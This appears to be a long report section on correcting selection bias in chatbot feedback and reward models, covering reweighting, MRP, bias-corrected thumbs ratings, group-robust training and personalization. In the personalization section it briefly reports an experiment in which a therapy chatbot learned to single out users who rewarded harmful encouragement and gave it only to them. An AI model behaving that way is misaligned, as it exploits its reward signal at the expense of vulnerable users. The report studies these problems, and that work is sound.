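The weights in the example add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 500 × 0.16 + 500 × 2.56 = 1,360. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,360, or about 735. This is about a quarter smaller than the company's actual sample, and the margin of error grows from roughly 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

If 950 of the judgments came from specialists and only 50 from everyday users, reweighting would lose much more precision. Each everyday user would need a weight of 16 and each specialist about 0.21, so one everyday user would count as much as 76 specialists. The 1,000 judgments would be only as precise as 78 equally weighted ones, and the margin of error, about 11 points, would be too wide for the company to tell whether most users prefer A.

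A common response is to cap the largest weights. In this example, a cap of 4 makes the estimate steadier by raising the effective sample size from 78 to 190. But it also moves the estimate further from the truth, from 46% to 55%, because everyday users now count for too little. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, a 2025 study of recommender systems, lists capping among the proposed remedies for noisy weights but says that choosing the right response probabilities remains a major challenge.

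### When silent users think differently

So far, the everyday users who leave feedback have had the same preferences as those who don't. Now suppose the silent ones choose A only 25% of the time, perhaps because the people who bother to respond are more confident writers. Only 1% of everyday users' messages get feedback, so the group's true preference for A is very close to 25%. If specialists are unaffected, the overall preference is about 34%:

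0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25% = 34%

Reweighting still gives 46%, because the difference doesn't appear in the feedback. The effective sample size also stays at 735, because Kish's formula measures only the noise that weighting adds, not bias.

Weighting can also remove only part of a bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examined how testing the faithfulness of an AI's written reasoning only on problems it solved affects the results. The measured faithfulness rate was about 58% on those problems, compared with 51% on all of them. Weighting the solved problems by how likely the AI was to solve problems with that many steps closed only 23% to 34% of the gap. Calculating this required results for the unsolved problems too. A company can't make the same calculation for its user feedback because it doesn't have the judgments of users who give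 none.

### Many small groups

Dividing users into narrower groups can make the silent users in each group more comparable to those who respond. New users in Portugal who write for a living, for example, may resemble one another more than specialists in general do. But with thousands of such groups, most would contain hardly any feedback, and some would contain none.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which pollsters call MRP, deals with this in two steps:

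1. A statistical model estimates the preference of every small group, or "cell", from the characteristics its members share with other people. Characteristics with little data behind them have less influence.
2. Post-stratification averages the cells according to their shares of the target population.

Suppose A and B are equally popular in the model's baseline group. If being a specialist doubles the odds of choosing A and being retired reduces them by a quarter, the model estimates that retired specialists choose A with odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. It can make this estimate even if no retired specialist left feedback, but the estimate will be wrong if retired specialists differ from both other specialists and other retired people.

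*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) tested MRP on polls that Xbox users answered on their consoles during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but only 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but only 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

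The researchers divided people into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election. With 345,858 respondents, each cell held about two people on average. They weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls, so the method could have been used before anyone knew who would turn out in 2012. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was off by 0.6 percentage points. For women aged 65 and over, who are presumably rare among Xbox players, their estimate was within a percentage point of the exit poll.

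The Xbox estimates were probably accurate largely because they adjusted for party and past vote. Most people vote for the same party again, so the Xbox players in a cell were likely to vote much like everyone else in it. No chatbot company is known to have an equally good predictor of which answers people like. Age, gender and ethnicity explained only about 5% of the differences between individual raters in the safety datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed. Profession or past ratings might work better, but a company would have to learn users' professions from something other than their feedback, and silent users have no past ratings.

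### Polls that moved when voters didn't

Polling is also a close parallel to drift in preference data. Most polls in 2012 showed large swings in support for the two presidential candidates, especially around the first debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote.

A small change in behaviour can produce this effect. Suppose a poll reaches equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 10% of each group respond. If a bad debate discourages Democrats and their response rate falls to 8%, their share of the poll drops from 50% to 44%, and their candidate appears to lose almost 6 points even though nobody has switched sides.

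Weighting by age and sex wouldn't fix this if the discouraged Democrats were of all ages and both sexes. In an earlier analysis of the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party as well, and little of the apparent swing remained. *Non-Representative Surveys*, a later polling study, extends MRP over time to separate changes in the sample from changes in opinion.

A chatbot company could face the same problem after an unpopular update. If annoyed specialists started rating more of their messages, weights based on last month's response rates would count them too heavily. The company would need to recalculate the weights each period, and it would need to already have recorded the characteristic that changed people's willingness to respond.

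### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

When the weights miss that characteristic, estimates can be far off, as they were in two of the vaccine surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of American adults with official vaccination figures. In May 2021, a survey that recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A large Census Bureau survey was 14 points too high. A well-designed panel of about 1,000 people a week was much more accurate.

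Both large surveys had used weights. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education or race. Those omissions can't fully explain the errors, because the Census survey did weight by education and race and its estimates were still far off. Perhaps people who trusted public institutions were more willing both to answer surveys and to get vaccinated.

The Facebook survey exaggerated the rise in vaccinations as well as the level. Few Americans had been vaccinated when the comparison began in January, so there was little room for a large overestimate then, but by May the survey was 17 points too high.

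Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why size gives so little protection. He shows that the error of an unweighted average is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, σ measures how much people's opinions vary, and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the data include it. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. When people choose whether to respond, ρ can be larger, and the square root magnifies it.

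For the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a tiny correlation, ρ, of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. In a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, the square root is almost 10. With σ at about 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 10 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people would typically have an error of about the same size.

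The formula depends on the fraction of the population that responds, not on how many people respond. Meng summarizes the consequence as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". For example, if a chatbot's traffic and feedback both grew tenfold and people's habits stayed the same, the error wouldn't change, but the reported margin of error would shrink by about two thirds.

Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's 250,000 responses were no more accurate than a random sample of about 10 people. In this report's chatbot comparison example, if silent everyday users choose A 25% of the time, the 1,000 weighted comparisons miss the truth by 12 points, making them about as accurate as 16 random comparisons rather than 735. In the thumbs example, where 80% of answers satisfied users but only 29% of ratings were positive, all the ratings together are less accurate than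 one random rating.

### An attempt to correct thumbs ratings

The thumbs example is so hard to correct because satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. The company sees 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down for every 1,000 answers, but several explanations fit:

| Share of answers that satisfied users | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
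| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

There are three unknowns and only two counts, so more ratings can't settle which row is right. Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tried to solve this by adding rough knowledge of how people use feedback buttons.

One method sorts conversations into topics by the meaning of the text. For each topic, a statistical model estimates the share of satisfactory answers, how often satisfied users give feedback, and how much more often dissatisfied users do. For topics with little feedback, the model also uses data from other topics. The method then averages the estimated shares of satisfactory answers, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, as in post-stratification.

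The added knowledge is a pair of loose starting assumptions, that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The model can revise both figures to fit the data. It makes no similar assumption about how good the answers are.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI models' answers. They counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, so the true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, depending on the topic. The raw average of the simulated ratings was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. The full method gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

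The researchers also varied the strength of the bias. This table gives each method's error in percentage points:

| Dissatisfied users' response rate, relative to satisfied users' | Raw average | Weighted by topic | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The full method's error stayed between 4 and 13 points. The paper's abstract reports errors of 25 to 43 points for the raw average, but its detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the full method did worse than no correction because it assumed a bias that wasn't there.

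The method's accuracy depended on knowledge of response habits. In the main test, four versions of the model without it missed the true figure by 22 to 33 points, and one of them overcorrected, to 85%. When the researchers repeated the main test 50 times with new random response rates, the full method's interval contained the true figure every time. But the interval was typically 40 points wide, so it would often fail to show whether most answers were satisfactory.

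The test also favoured the method in some ways. The assumed response rate of 7% was exactly the average the simulation used for satisfied users. About 17% of the simulated answers received feedback, whereas the researchers put the usual rate in real products at 0.5% to 5%. The method also discarded the 49% of answers that fitted no clear topic. If unusual requests get worse answers, leaving them out would make a real chatbot look better than it is.

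Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company estimate the two starting assumptions from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, provisionally guessing that half of all answers are satisfactory. In the thumbs example, this gives response rates of 1.6% and 4%, the middle row of the table above. But those rates fit the counts best if 50% of users are satisfied, which is the company's initial guess, while the true figure is 80%.

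The researchers reply that the assumptions are loose enough to allow for a wrong guess, and that a company can set them once and keep them for as long as its feedback buttons stay the same. That advice could fail if the population of users shifts. If newcomers complain less readily than enthusiasts, response rates will change even though the buttons haven't, and the drop in complaints may lead the model to overestimate the quality of the answers.

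Morandi and Viswanathan also describe alarms that would go off if the mix of topics shifted, a topic's estimated quality changed or more conversations fitted no known topic. They haven't tested how often these alarms would catch real changes or go off by mistake. Since the alarms track topics and ratings instead of people, they wouldn't show whether the users or the AI had changed.

Morandi and Viswanathan mention one real product where the raw figure was 34% and the corrected figure was 83%. Both numbers come from an earlier disclosure that shares an author with their paper, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). The 83% was produced by a correction, so it isn't independent evidence that the correction works. Morandi and Viswanathan leave checking the correction against labelled data from a real product to future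 work.

### What a small random sample adds

A company could find the missing number by asking users whether randomly chosen answers satisfied them. If 80% did, satisfied users would be responding 0.8% ÷ 80% = 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 2% ÷ 20% = 10% of the time. Each thumbs-up would then get a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of 10, so the 8 thumbs-up would count as 800 and the 20 thumbs-down as 200.

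The company doesn't need the weights to measure average satisfaction, because it can calculate that directly from the survey. But a few thousand survey responses are too few to train a reward model on every kind of request. The weights let the company use the survey to correct a much larger collection of ordinary feedback.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, did this with the Yahoo music ratings. They used about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs to estimate how likely listeners were to rate songs they liked or disliked. They then trained a model on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen themselves. Training normally tries to make the total error as small as possible:

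total error = Σ (error on each rating × weight of that rating)

Ordinary training gives every rating a weight of 1. Schnabel and colleagues instead weighted each rating by one divided by the estimated chance that the listener would rate that song. When they tested the model on the remaining random songs, its average error fell from 1.15 to 0.81 stars.

They also asked 290 paid workers to shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate coats they had looked at as well as coats picked at random. This time, the weights came from facts about the workers and coats, such as age group and coat type, rather than from a random sample of ratings. The average error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86 points. The two tests differ in many ways, but the results fit the idea that weights work best when they reflect people's opinions and not just their characteristics.

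The weights don't have to be perfect. In simulations based on film ratings, weighted training beat ordinary training even when the response rates were poorly estimated. But large mistakes still matter. If users respond 1% of the time and the company estimates 2%, their judgments get half the weight they should.

### Correcting a reward model is harder than correcting an average

The same weights can change what a reward model learns. In the cover letter example, A leads B by 0.20 points with unweighted feedback. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, A's win rate falls to 46% and B leads by 0.16 points, so training would favour B, the warm answer.

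However, weights that correct an average can leave a reward model wrong about particular kinds of questions. Suppose half of the 1,000 comparisons concern cover letters and half concern speeches, and each group's preference for bluntness is the same in both. Everyday users gave 400 of the 500 judgments on cover letters, but only 100 of the 500 on speeches. With the same weights as before, A's win rate is 42% for cover letters and 55% for speeches. The weighted average is still 46%, but if specialists send 20% of the messages about each, A's win rate should be 46% for both. The company would need separate weights for each kind of question, each based on less feedback.

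Conversely, some weights matter for an average but barely affect a reward model. Weighting by topic, for example, can change the overall approval rate, but the reward model's input already shows whether a question is about code or a breakup. The model needs weights mainly for differences that its input doesn't show, such as who is judging or whether a bad answer makes people more likely to respond.

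*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested a correction of this kind for signals such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or had no reason to copy it. The method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate whether the user liked the answer and another to estimate whether they would act on their opinion. It uses both estimates to divide the uncopied answers between the two explanations.

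The researchers took three public datasets with known ratings, hid the ratings and simulated which answers users would copy. They then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain:

| Dataset | No correction | Inverse-probability weighting | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 59% | 79% |

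Inverse-probability weighting helped little and made one model worse, partly because it treated every uncopied answer as disliked. ImplicitRM did better on all three datasets. An AI trained with its reward model also scored higher on safety tests than one trained with the uncorrected reward model. But the proof that ImplicitRM removes the bias assumes that its estimates of how likely each explanation is are correct, and researchers can't check this from real feedback.

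Real music ratings and simulated chatbot feedback therefore provide some support for correcting a reward model, but there is apparently none yet from a chatbot's real users. A company could test the correction by training two reward models on the same thumbs ratings, one with weights and one without, and checking which better predicts users' judgments of randomly chosen answers.

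## Can training keep groups apart instead of averaging them?

Training can keep groups' preferences apart, but the company must still decide what to do when the groups want different answers. It can look for an answer that no group dislikes much, or give different people different answers. Votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, suggest that users would gain more from answers fitted to their own tastes than from a better choice for the average person, but that estimate relies on simulated users. Researchers have tried most alternatives to averaging only on small models, often with simulated raters.

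### A quota for each group

The simplest alternative is stratified collection, in which a company gathers a fixed number of judgments from each group. In the cover letter example, suppose specialists would supply 950 of 1,000 comparisons if the company set no quotas. From the other 50, the company would estimate that about 40% of everyday users prefer the blunt answer, with a margin of error of 14 points. A quota of 500 per group would cut that margin to about 4 points. The company could then average the two groups' results in proportions that match its users, and change the proportions later without collecting more data.

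In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. They trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives' ratings. The gaps for the other two pairs were 4.7 and 3.4 points.

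People within each group still disagreed a lot about which answers were toxic. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on every individual rating, which keeps this disagreement in the data, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote.

Quotas get harder to fill as a company adds characteristics. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes an attempt to pick a panel of PRISM raters that resembled American adults in seven ways, including religion, education and age. The largest panel that came within a tenth of every target had 145 of PRISM's 1,500 participants. Some panel members came from other countries, because the quotas didn't cover where people lived. Quotas also can't ensure that the people who respond think like the members of their group who don't.

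### A reward model for each group

A company can also train a separate reward model on each group's judgments. The specialists' model would score the blunt answer 0.85 points above the warm one, because ln(70/30) = 0.85. The everyday users' model would score it 0.41 points below. If specialists' share of the feedback fell from 80% to 20%, neither gap would change, though the specialists' model would have less training data. Distributional preference learning can reveal that people disagree about bluntness, but separate models also show which group prefers which answer.

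Keeping groups apart in training normally requires a record of each rater's group. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this by starting with two reward models and assigning each rater to the model that better predicts that person's choices. They then retrain each model on the raters assigned to it and repeat the process. With 60 simulated raters from two groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after the fourth round.

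Real raters would be harder to sort into groups than simulated ones. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which also proposes keeping groups' preferences separate, programs its raters to favour short, detailed or technical answers with 80% to 85% consistency. The groups Ali and colleagues studied were far less uniform.

Sorting raters into groups also requires several judgments from each person. The typical annotator in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. A company that unlinks feedback from user IDs, as Anthropic does, might not be able to sort its raters.

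The company must also choose how finely to divide people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that very small groups leave too little data for each model, while large ones can hide disagreements among their members.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses no group labels. It tries to infer from the pooled comparisons how much support each set of preferences has, so that the AI's answers can reflect each set in proportion to its support. But different populations can produce the same pooled votes. If answer A wins 55% of comparisons, the raters could be two equal groups that choose it 70% and 40% of the time, or one group split 55 to 45. The method needs extra assumptions to choose between such explanations.

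### Training for the worst-off group

Separate reward models don't settle which answer the AI should give. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, judges each version of the AI by the group it serves worst:

score of an AI = lowest of the groups' average rewards − penalty for moving away from the starting point

Suppose the two groups in the cover letter example rate three answers out of 10, including a new one that is frank but friendly:

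| Answer | Specialists | Everyday users | Average with 80% specialists | Average with 20% specialists | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Warm | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Frank but friendly | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Training on the average would favour the blunt answer at first and the warm one later. MaxMin would favour the third answer throughout, because its objective doesn't include group sizes. However, this can lower the average rating. When specialists make up 80% of users, the third answer averages 6.3, compared with 7.4 for the blunt answer.

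Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin on three pairs of groups, using GPT-4 both to simulate the raters and to judge the results. By the second group's standards, the MaxMin model beat the original model in 56% to 60% of comparisons. A model trained on pooled feedback, with the first group ten times as large, won about 45%. But they seem to have trained the MaxMin model on equal numbers of raters from each group, so the fairer comparison is pooled training with equal groups, which won 52% to 54%. The first group also did slightly better under MaxMin than under either of these pooled models, but in each pair it did slightly better still under pooled training with a moderate imbalance in its favour (two or six to one). Each figure is based on only 50 prompts.

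MaxMin works less well when the worst-off group is small, because that group's reward model has little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the original experiments and found that the smaller group had to make up about 20% of raters before it fared roughly as well as the larger one. A population shift can therefore still hurt a shrinking group, even though the objective doesn't weight groups by size.

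One method learns a set of shared features from everyone's judgments and lets each group weight them differently. In a test with film reviews where the minority made up 1% of raters, it raised the minority's score from 0.59 to 0.69. Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would have given 0.81. On maths problems, the method helped when the minority was 10% or less but did worse than MaxMin at 15% and 20%.

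Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, pursue a similar goal without reward models. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also belongs to an unrelated and better-known training method.) They add each rater's group to the prompt and train the AI directly on the comparisons. During training, they keep giving more weight to the groups whose choices the AI predicts worst:

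new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × group's prediction error)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.7 and 0.5. With a step size of 1, the first group's weight rises to 55% after one round. If the errors stayed the same for ten rounds, that weight would reach 88%. In practice, the extra weight should reduce the first group's error and slow the rise.

This differs from the statistical weights that correct for a group's size. In one simulation where the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size changed nothing, while the new method reduced the worst group's error. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved predictions for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, they always treated a country's most popular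 answer as the preferred one, which removed disagreement within countries. They also say the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it can lower average performance.

It can also be unclear which group is worst off. Comparisons show only the gaps between answers, so adding 2 points to every score from the everyday users' reward model would not change its predictions. But in the table above, that change would make the blunt answer the MaxMin choice, with a lowest rating of 7. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by comparing prediction errors. A group whose members disagree among themselves will always be hard to predict, though, so under their method it could keep gaining weight without getting better answers.

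Reported gains for the worst group can also be misleading. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, examined attempts to improve AI models by rewording their instructions. In one test, the best of 36 versions raised the worst group's accuracy by 1.9 points, but chance alone would have produced an apparent gain of 2.7. In another, the initially worst language gained 6.1 points, but the worst-group score barely changed because a different language became the worst. Preference training could produce similarly misleading results when researchers compare many versions on small groups.

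*MPO* (2025) notes that MaxMin requires several reward models and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. These problems may also discourage companies from using it.

### Fitting answers to the person

A company doesn't have to compromise between users if it can give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a minimal example. Two equally common kinds of user prefer opposite answers, and each gets a value of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average value of ½, but giving each kind of user their preferred answer raises the average to 1.

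Real groups overlap, since a specialist may also be retired. With ten overlapping groups, a company could need up to 1,024 separate policies to cover every combination. Brodkey and colleagues instead learn one set of answer probabilities per group and blend the sets for the groups a user belongs to. They tested this by choosing which of four coffees to serve each person, using ratings from 3,369 people. The worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best single policy for that group would have given it. The figure was about 78% for a method that learned one policy for everyone, which was lower than the 89% for serving the four coffees at random.

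Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much chatbot users could gain. They used about 128,000 English-language votes from Arena, cast in mid-2024 and mid-2025, to work out how much people value features such as accuracy, length and tables, and how widely their tastes vary. On average, people liked tables, but an estimated 42% preferred the same answer without one. The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and predicted how often they would prefer a chosen answer to the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user:

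| How the system chooses an answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing only the prompt | 54% |
| Picks from ten models' answers, having also seen 40 of the user's choices | 60% |
| Picks from ten models' answers, knowing the user's tastes exactly | 65% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro what the user likes | 68% |

The third method got 69% of its gain in satisfaction from knowing the user. The fourth uses far fewer resources because it needs only one answer. Answers written for one user won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes, so the instructions did not simply make answers better for everybody.

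These predictions could be too optimistic. Fradkin and colleagues didn't follow individual voters over time, so some of what looks like variation between people may be the same person wanting different things on different days. Links account for 42% of the gain from instructions, and a link counts toward that gain whether or not it works. Arena's voters may also have different tastes from the general public.

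Personalization would protect existing users from a population shift, because feedback from newcomers wouldn't change what the system has learned about anyone else. But newcomers would start with answers chosen for the average user. In the cover letter example, everyday users leave feedback on 1% of their messages, so collecting 40 choices from one of them would take about 4,000 messages, compared with 1,000 for a specialist. A company that learned tastes only from feedback would therefore best serve the users who give it most often, while everyone else would get answers based on an average that may be out of date. Letting users state their preferences would avoid the wait.

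Personalization can also give people what they like at the expense of what is good for them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, though part of this may reflect errors by the AI model that graded the answers. Training a system only on those users' choices would do little to make its answers to them truthful. In the therapy chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues, the AI learned to identify the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement and gave it only to them.

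### Giving recent feedback more weight

A company that wants to serve its current users can also count old judgments less. This still produces a single average, but one that follows the latest raters. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call their version Non-Stationary DPO, after a method that trains an AI directly on comparisons. Each judgment gets the weight:

weight = γ^(number of time steps before the newest data)

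Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a judgment's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. By Kish's formula, 100 equally large monthly batches weighted this way are only about as precise as 39 unweighted batches.

In their main test of gradual change, Son and colleagues started with survey answers from the United States and shifted the percentages toward those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 steps. The AI then predicted preferences at the final step. Non-Stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to the prompt didn't help much. In other tests, most preferences reversed suddenly near the end of the data, and Non-Stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 points. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did about equally well.

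The country test models a population shift equally well. Halfway through, the blended percentages are what a survey of equal numbers of Americans and Germans would show, even if nobody in either country had changed their mind. The method doesn't require knowing whether people's opinions or the mix of people changed, because it assumes that the latest preferences are the right target.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the company has two equally large batches of comparisons and specialists now send 20% of messages, so the true preference for the blunt answer is 46%. In the first case below, specialists used to send 80% of messages and everyone is equally likely to respond. In the second, the users never changed, but specialists rushed to try a new model and supplied 80% of the recent feedback:

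| | Older batch | Recent batch | Equal weights | Older batch counted one tenth as much | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The users changed | 64% | 46% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| Only the responders changed | 46% | 64% | 55% | 62% | 46% |

Discounting nearly removes the error in the first case and almost doubles it in the second. The company can't tell from the dates alone which case it is in. It would have to compare the people who gave recent feedback with its current users.

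Recent data can mislead even when the raters are the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* points out that people's judgments can fluctuate under stable conditions, so a company that discounts old judgments too quickly may follow noise. A more selective method would discount them only for people whose tastes have changed. *PEARL* (2026) tests this in a simulation where about three quarters of users gradually reverse their preferences. Its method overtook a simpler one in the fourth round of training and was 3.6 points ahead after ten.

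### What each method needs

The methods differ in the records they require and in how they cope when group shares move again:

| Method | What the company must know | If group shares change again | Known use in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Each rater's group | It can average the same results in new proportions | Research datasets and HUMAINE's ranking, but no known chatbot |
| Separate reward models | Each rater's group, or which judgments came from the same person | Scores stay valid, but shrinking groups supply less data | None known |
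| Worst-off group | Usually the same, though some versions also need each user's group when answering | The goal stays the same, but rare groups may get worse answers | None known |
| Personalization | Each user's tastes when answering | Existing users keep their answers, while newcomers start with the default | ChatGPT has custom instructions and memory |
| Time-discounting | The date of each judgment | It follows whoever gave feedback recently | Meta and Cursor have trained on recent users' data, but not with this formula as far as is known |

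A large product can tailor answers to individuals, as ChatGPT does with memory and custom instructions, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI trains on each group's feedback separately.

All the methods except time-discounting also assume that the company already knows the relevant groups or tastes. If a chatbot spread to schools, a company with reward models for specialists and everyday users might have none that fitted teachers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a more flexible system, which represents each rater's preferences as a mixture of a few basic reward functions. The company would choose a "jury" from these simulated raters and update it over time. It could then avoid training a new reward model for every group, if the newcomers' tastes were mixtures of those already in the data.

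## Should companies reweight feedback, and toward whom?

Companies should usually reweight feedback when the people who leave it differ from the people they want it to represent. Choosing whom to represent is partly a value judgment, so companies can't settle it with a formula. The right choice also depends on the topic, since pharmacists are good judges of an answer about dosage but have no special claim to judge a joke. OpenAI has asked members of the public how its models should behave, but no major AI company is known to publish how much each group's feedback counts in training.

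### Five possible targets

A company that wants to give as many satisfying answers as possible should weight its current users' feedback by how many messages they send. Someone who relies on a chatbot fifty times a day also has more to lose from a bad update than someone who opens it once a month.

Counting by person gives each user equal weight, however often they use the chatbot. A programmer's fiftieth question of the day may matter much less than another person's only question that month, which might be about a frightening test result. Counting by person also stops a few heavy users from shaping the chatbot for everyone else.

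The general public includes people who have never used the chatbot and people who gave up on it. Some may stay away because of how it answers, and companies can't learn that from current users' feedback. If a chatbot becomes a common source of advice and information, people who don't use it also have an interest in how it behaves. But non-users would have to judge answers to questions they never asked.

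Some answers matter most to someone outside the conversation. When a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the tenant bears the consequences. This is a reason to count feedback from everyone affected, but the company would have to find these people and decide how much weight to give each person's stake.

Finally, some answers are right or wrong no matter who likes them, which is an argument for giving more weight to feedback from people with relevant expertise. Laypeople can miss differences that experts notice, as in the small medical study described earlier. But experts can also mistake their own tastes for knowledge.

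The choice among these targets can reverse which answer is preferred. In the earlier example, 100 daily users choose the blunt answer about the cover letter 70% of the time, and 700 weekly users choose it 40% of the time. Suppose another 1,200 people don't use chatbots, partly because they find chatbots gushing, and would choose the blunt answer 60% of the time. The people most affected are 450 job seekers, who choose it 40% of the time, and 50 recruiters who have to read the letters, who choose it 80% of the time. Career advisers choose it 75% of the time.

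| Target population | Preference for the blunt answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Current users, by message | 55% | Blunt |
| Current users, by person | 44% | Warm |
| General public | 54% | Blunt |
| Everyone affected, by person | 44% | Warm |
| Everyone affected, with job seekers and recruiters counting equally | 60% | Blunt |
| Career advisers | 75% | Blunt |

The numbers are invented, but no amount of extra data would show which row the company should use. The company can calculate several rows, and if the same answer comes out ahead in all of them, the choice of target doesn't matter for that question. Otherwise, someone at the company has to choose a target and should be able to defend that choice.

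### What are raters for?

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that companies rarely make clear what role raters' judgments are supposed to play. He distinguishes three possible roles, each with different implications for who should be represented.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. A good rater chooses what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule any judgment they disagree with. On this model, the rater pool doesn't need to resemble the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and when they hired raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

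In the evidence model, raters know something that the designers don't. To judge whether a drug dose is safe, the company needs raters with medical knowledge. A varied group can also help with questions of fact, because people often notice harms that outsiders would miss. A wheelchair user, for example, may see that a travel plan depends on a station without a lift. The company would need some wheelchair users among its raters, but not necessarily in proportion to their share of the population.

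Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. Raters used for this purpose should resemble the community. Coyne adds that the company should keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer instead of recording only the majority's answer, because disagreement is part of what it is trying to measure.

In the authority model, raters help decide how the AI should behave because of who they are, even if they have no special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks they could have this authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to give their decisions some binding force.

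The models therefore recommend different responses when the general public replaces enthusiasts among the people giving feedback:

| Role of raters | Whom they should represent | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The designers | Train new raters to apply the designers' standards |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Make sure enough of them still give feedback |
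| Supply evidence about a community's views | That community | Reweight the feedback to match it |
| Exercise authority | The public | Recruit a representative panel and commit to respecting its decisions |

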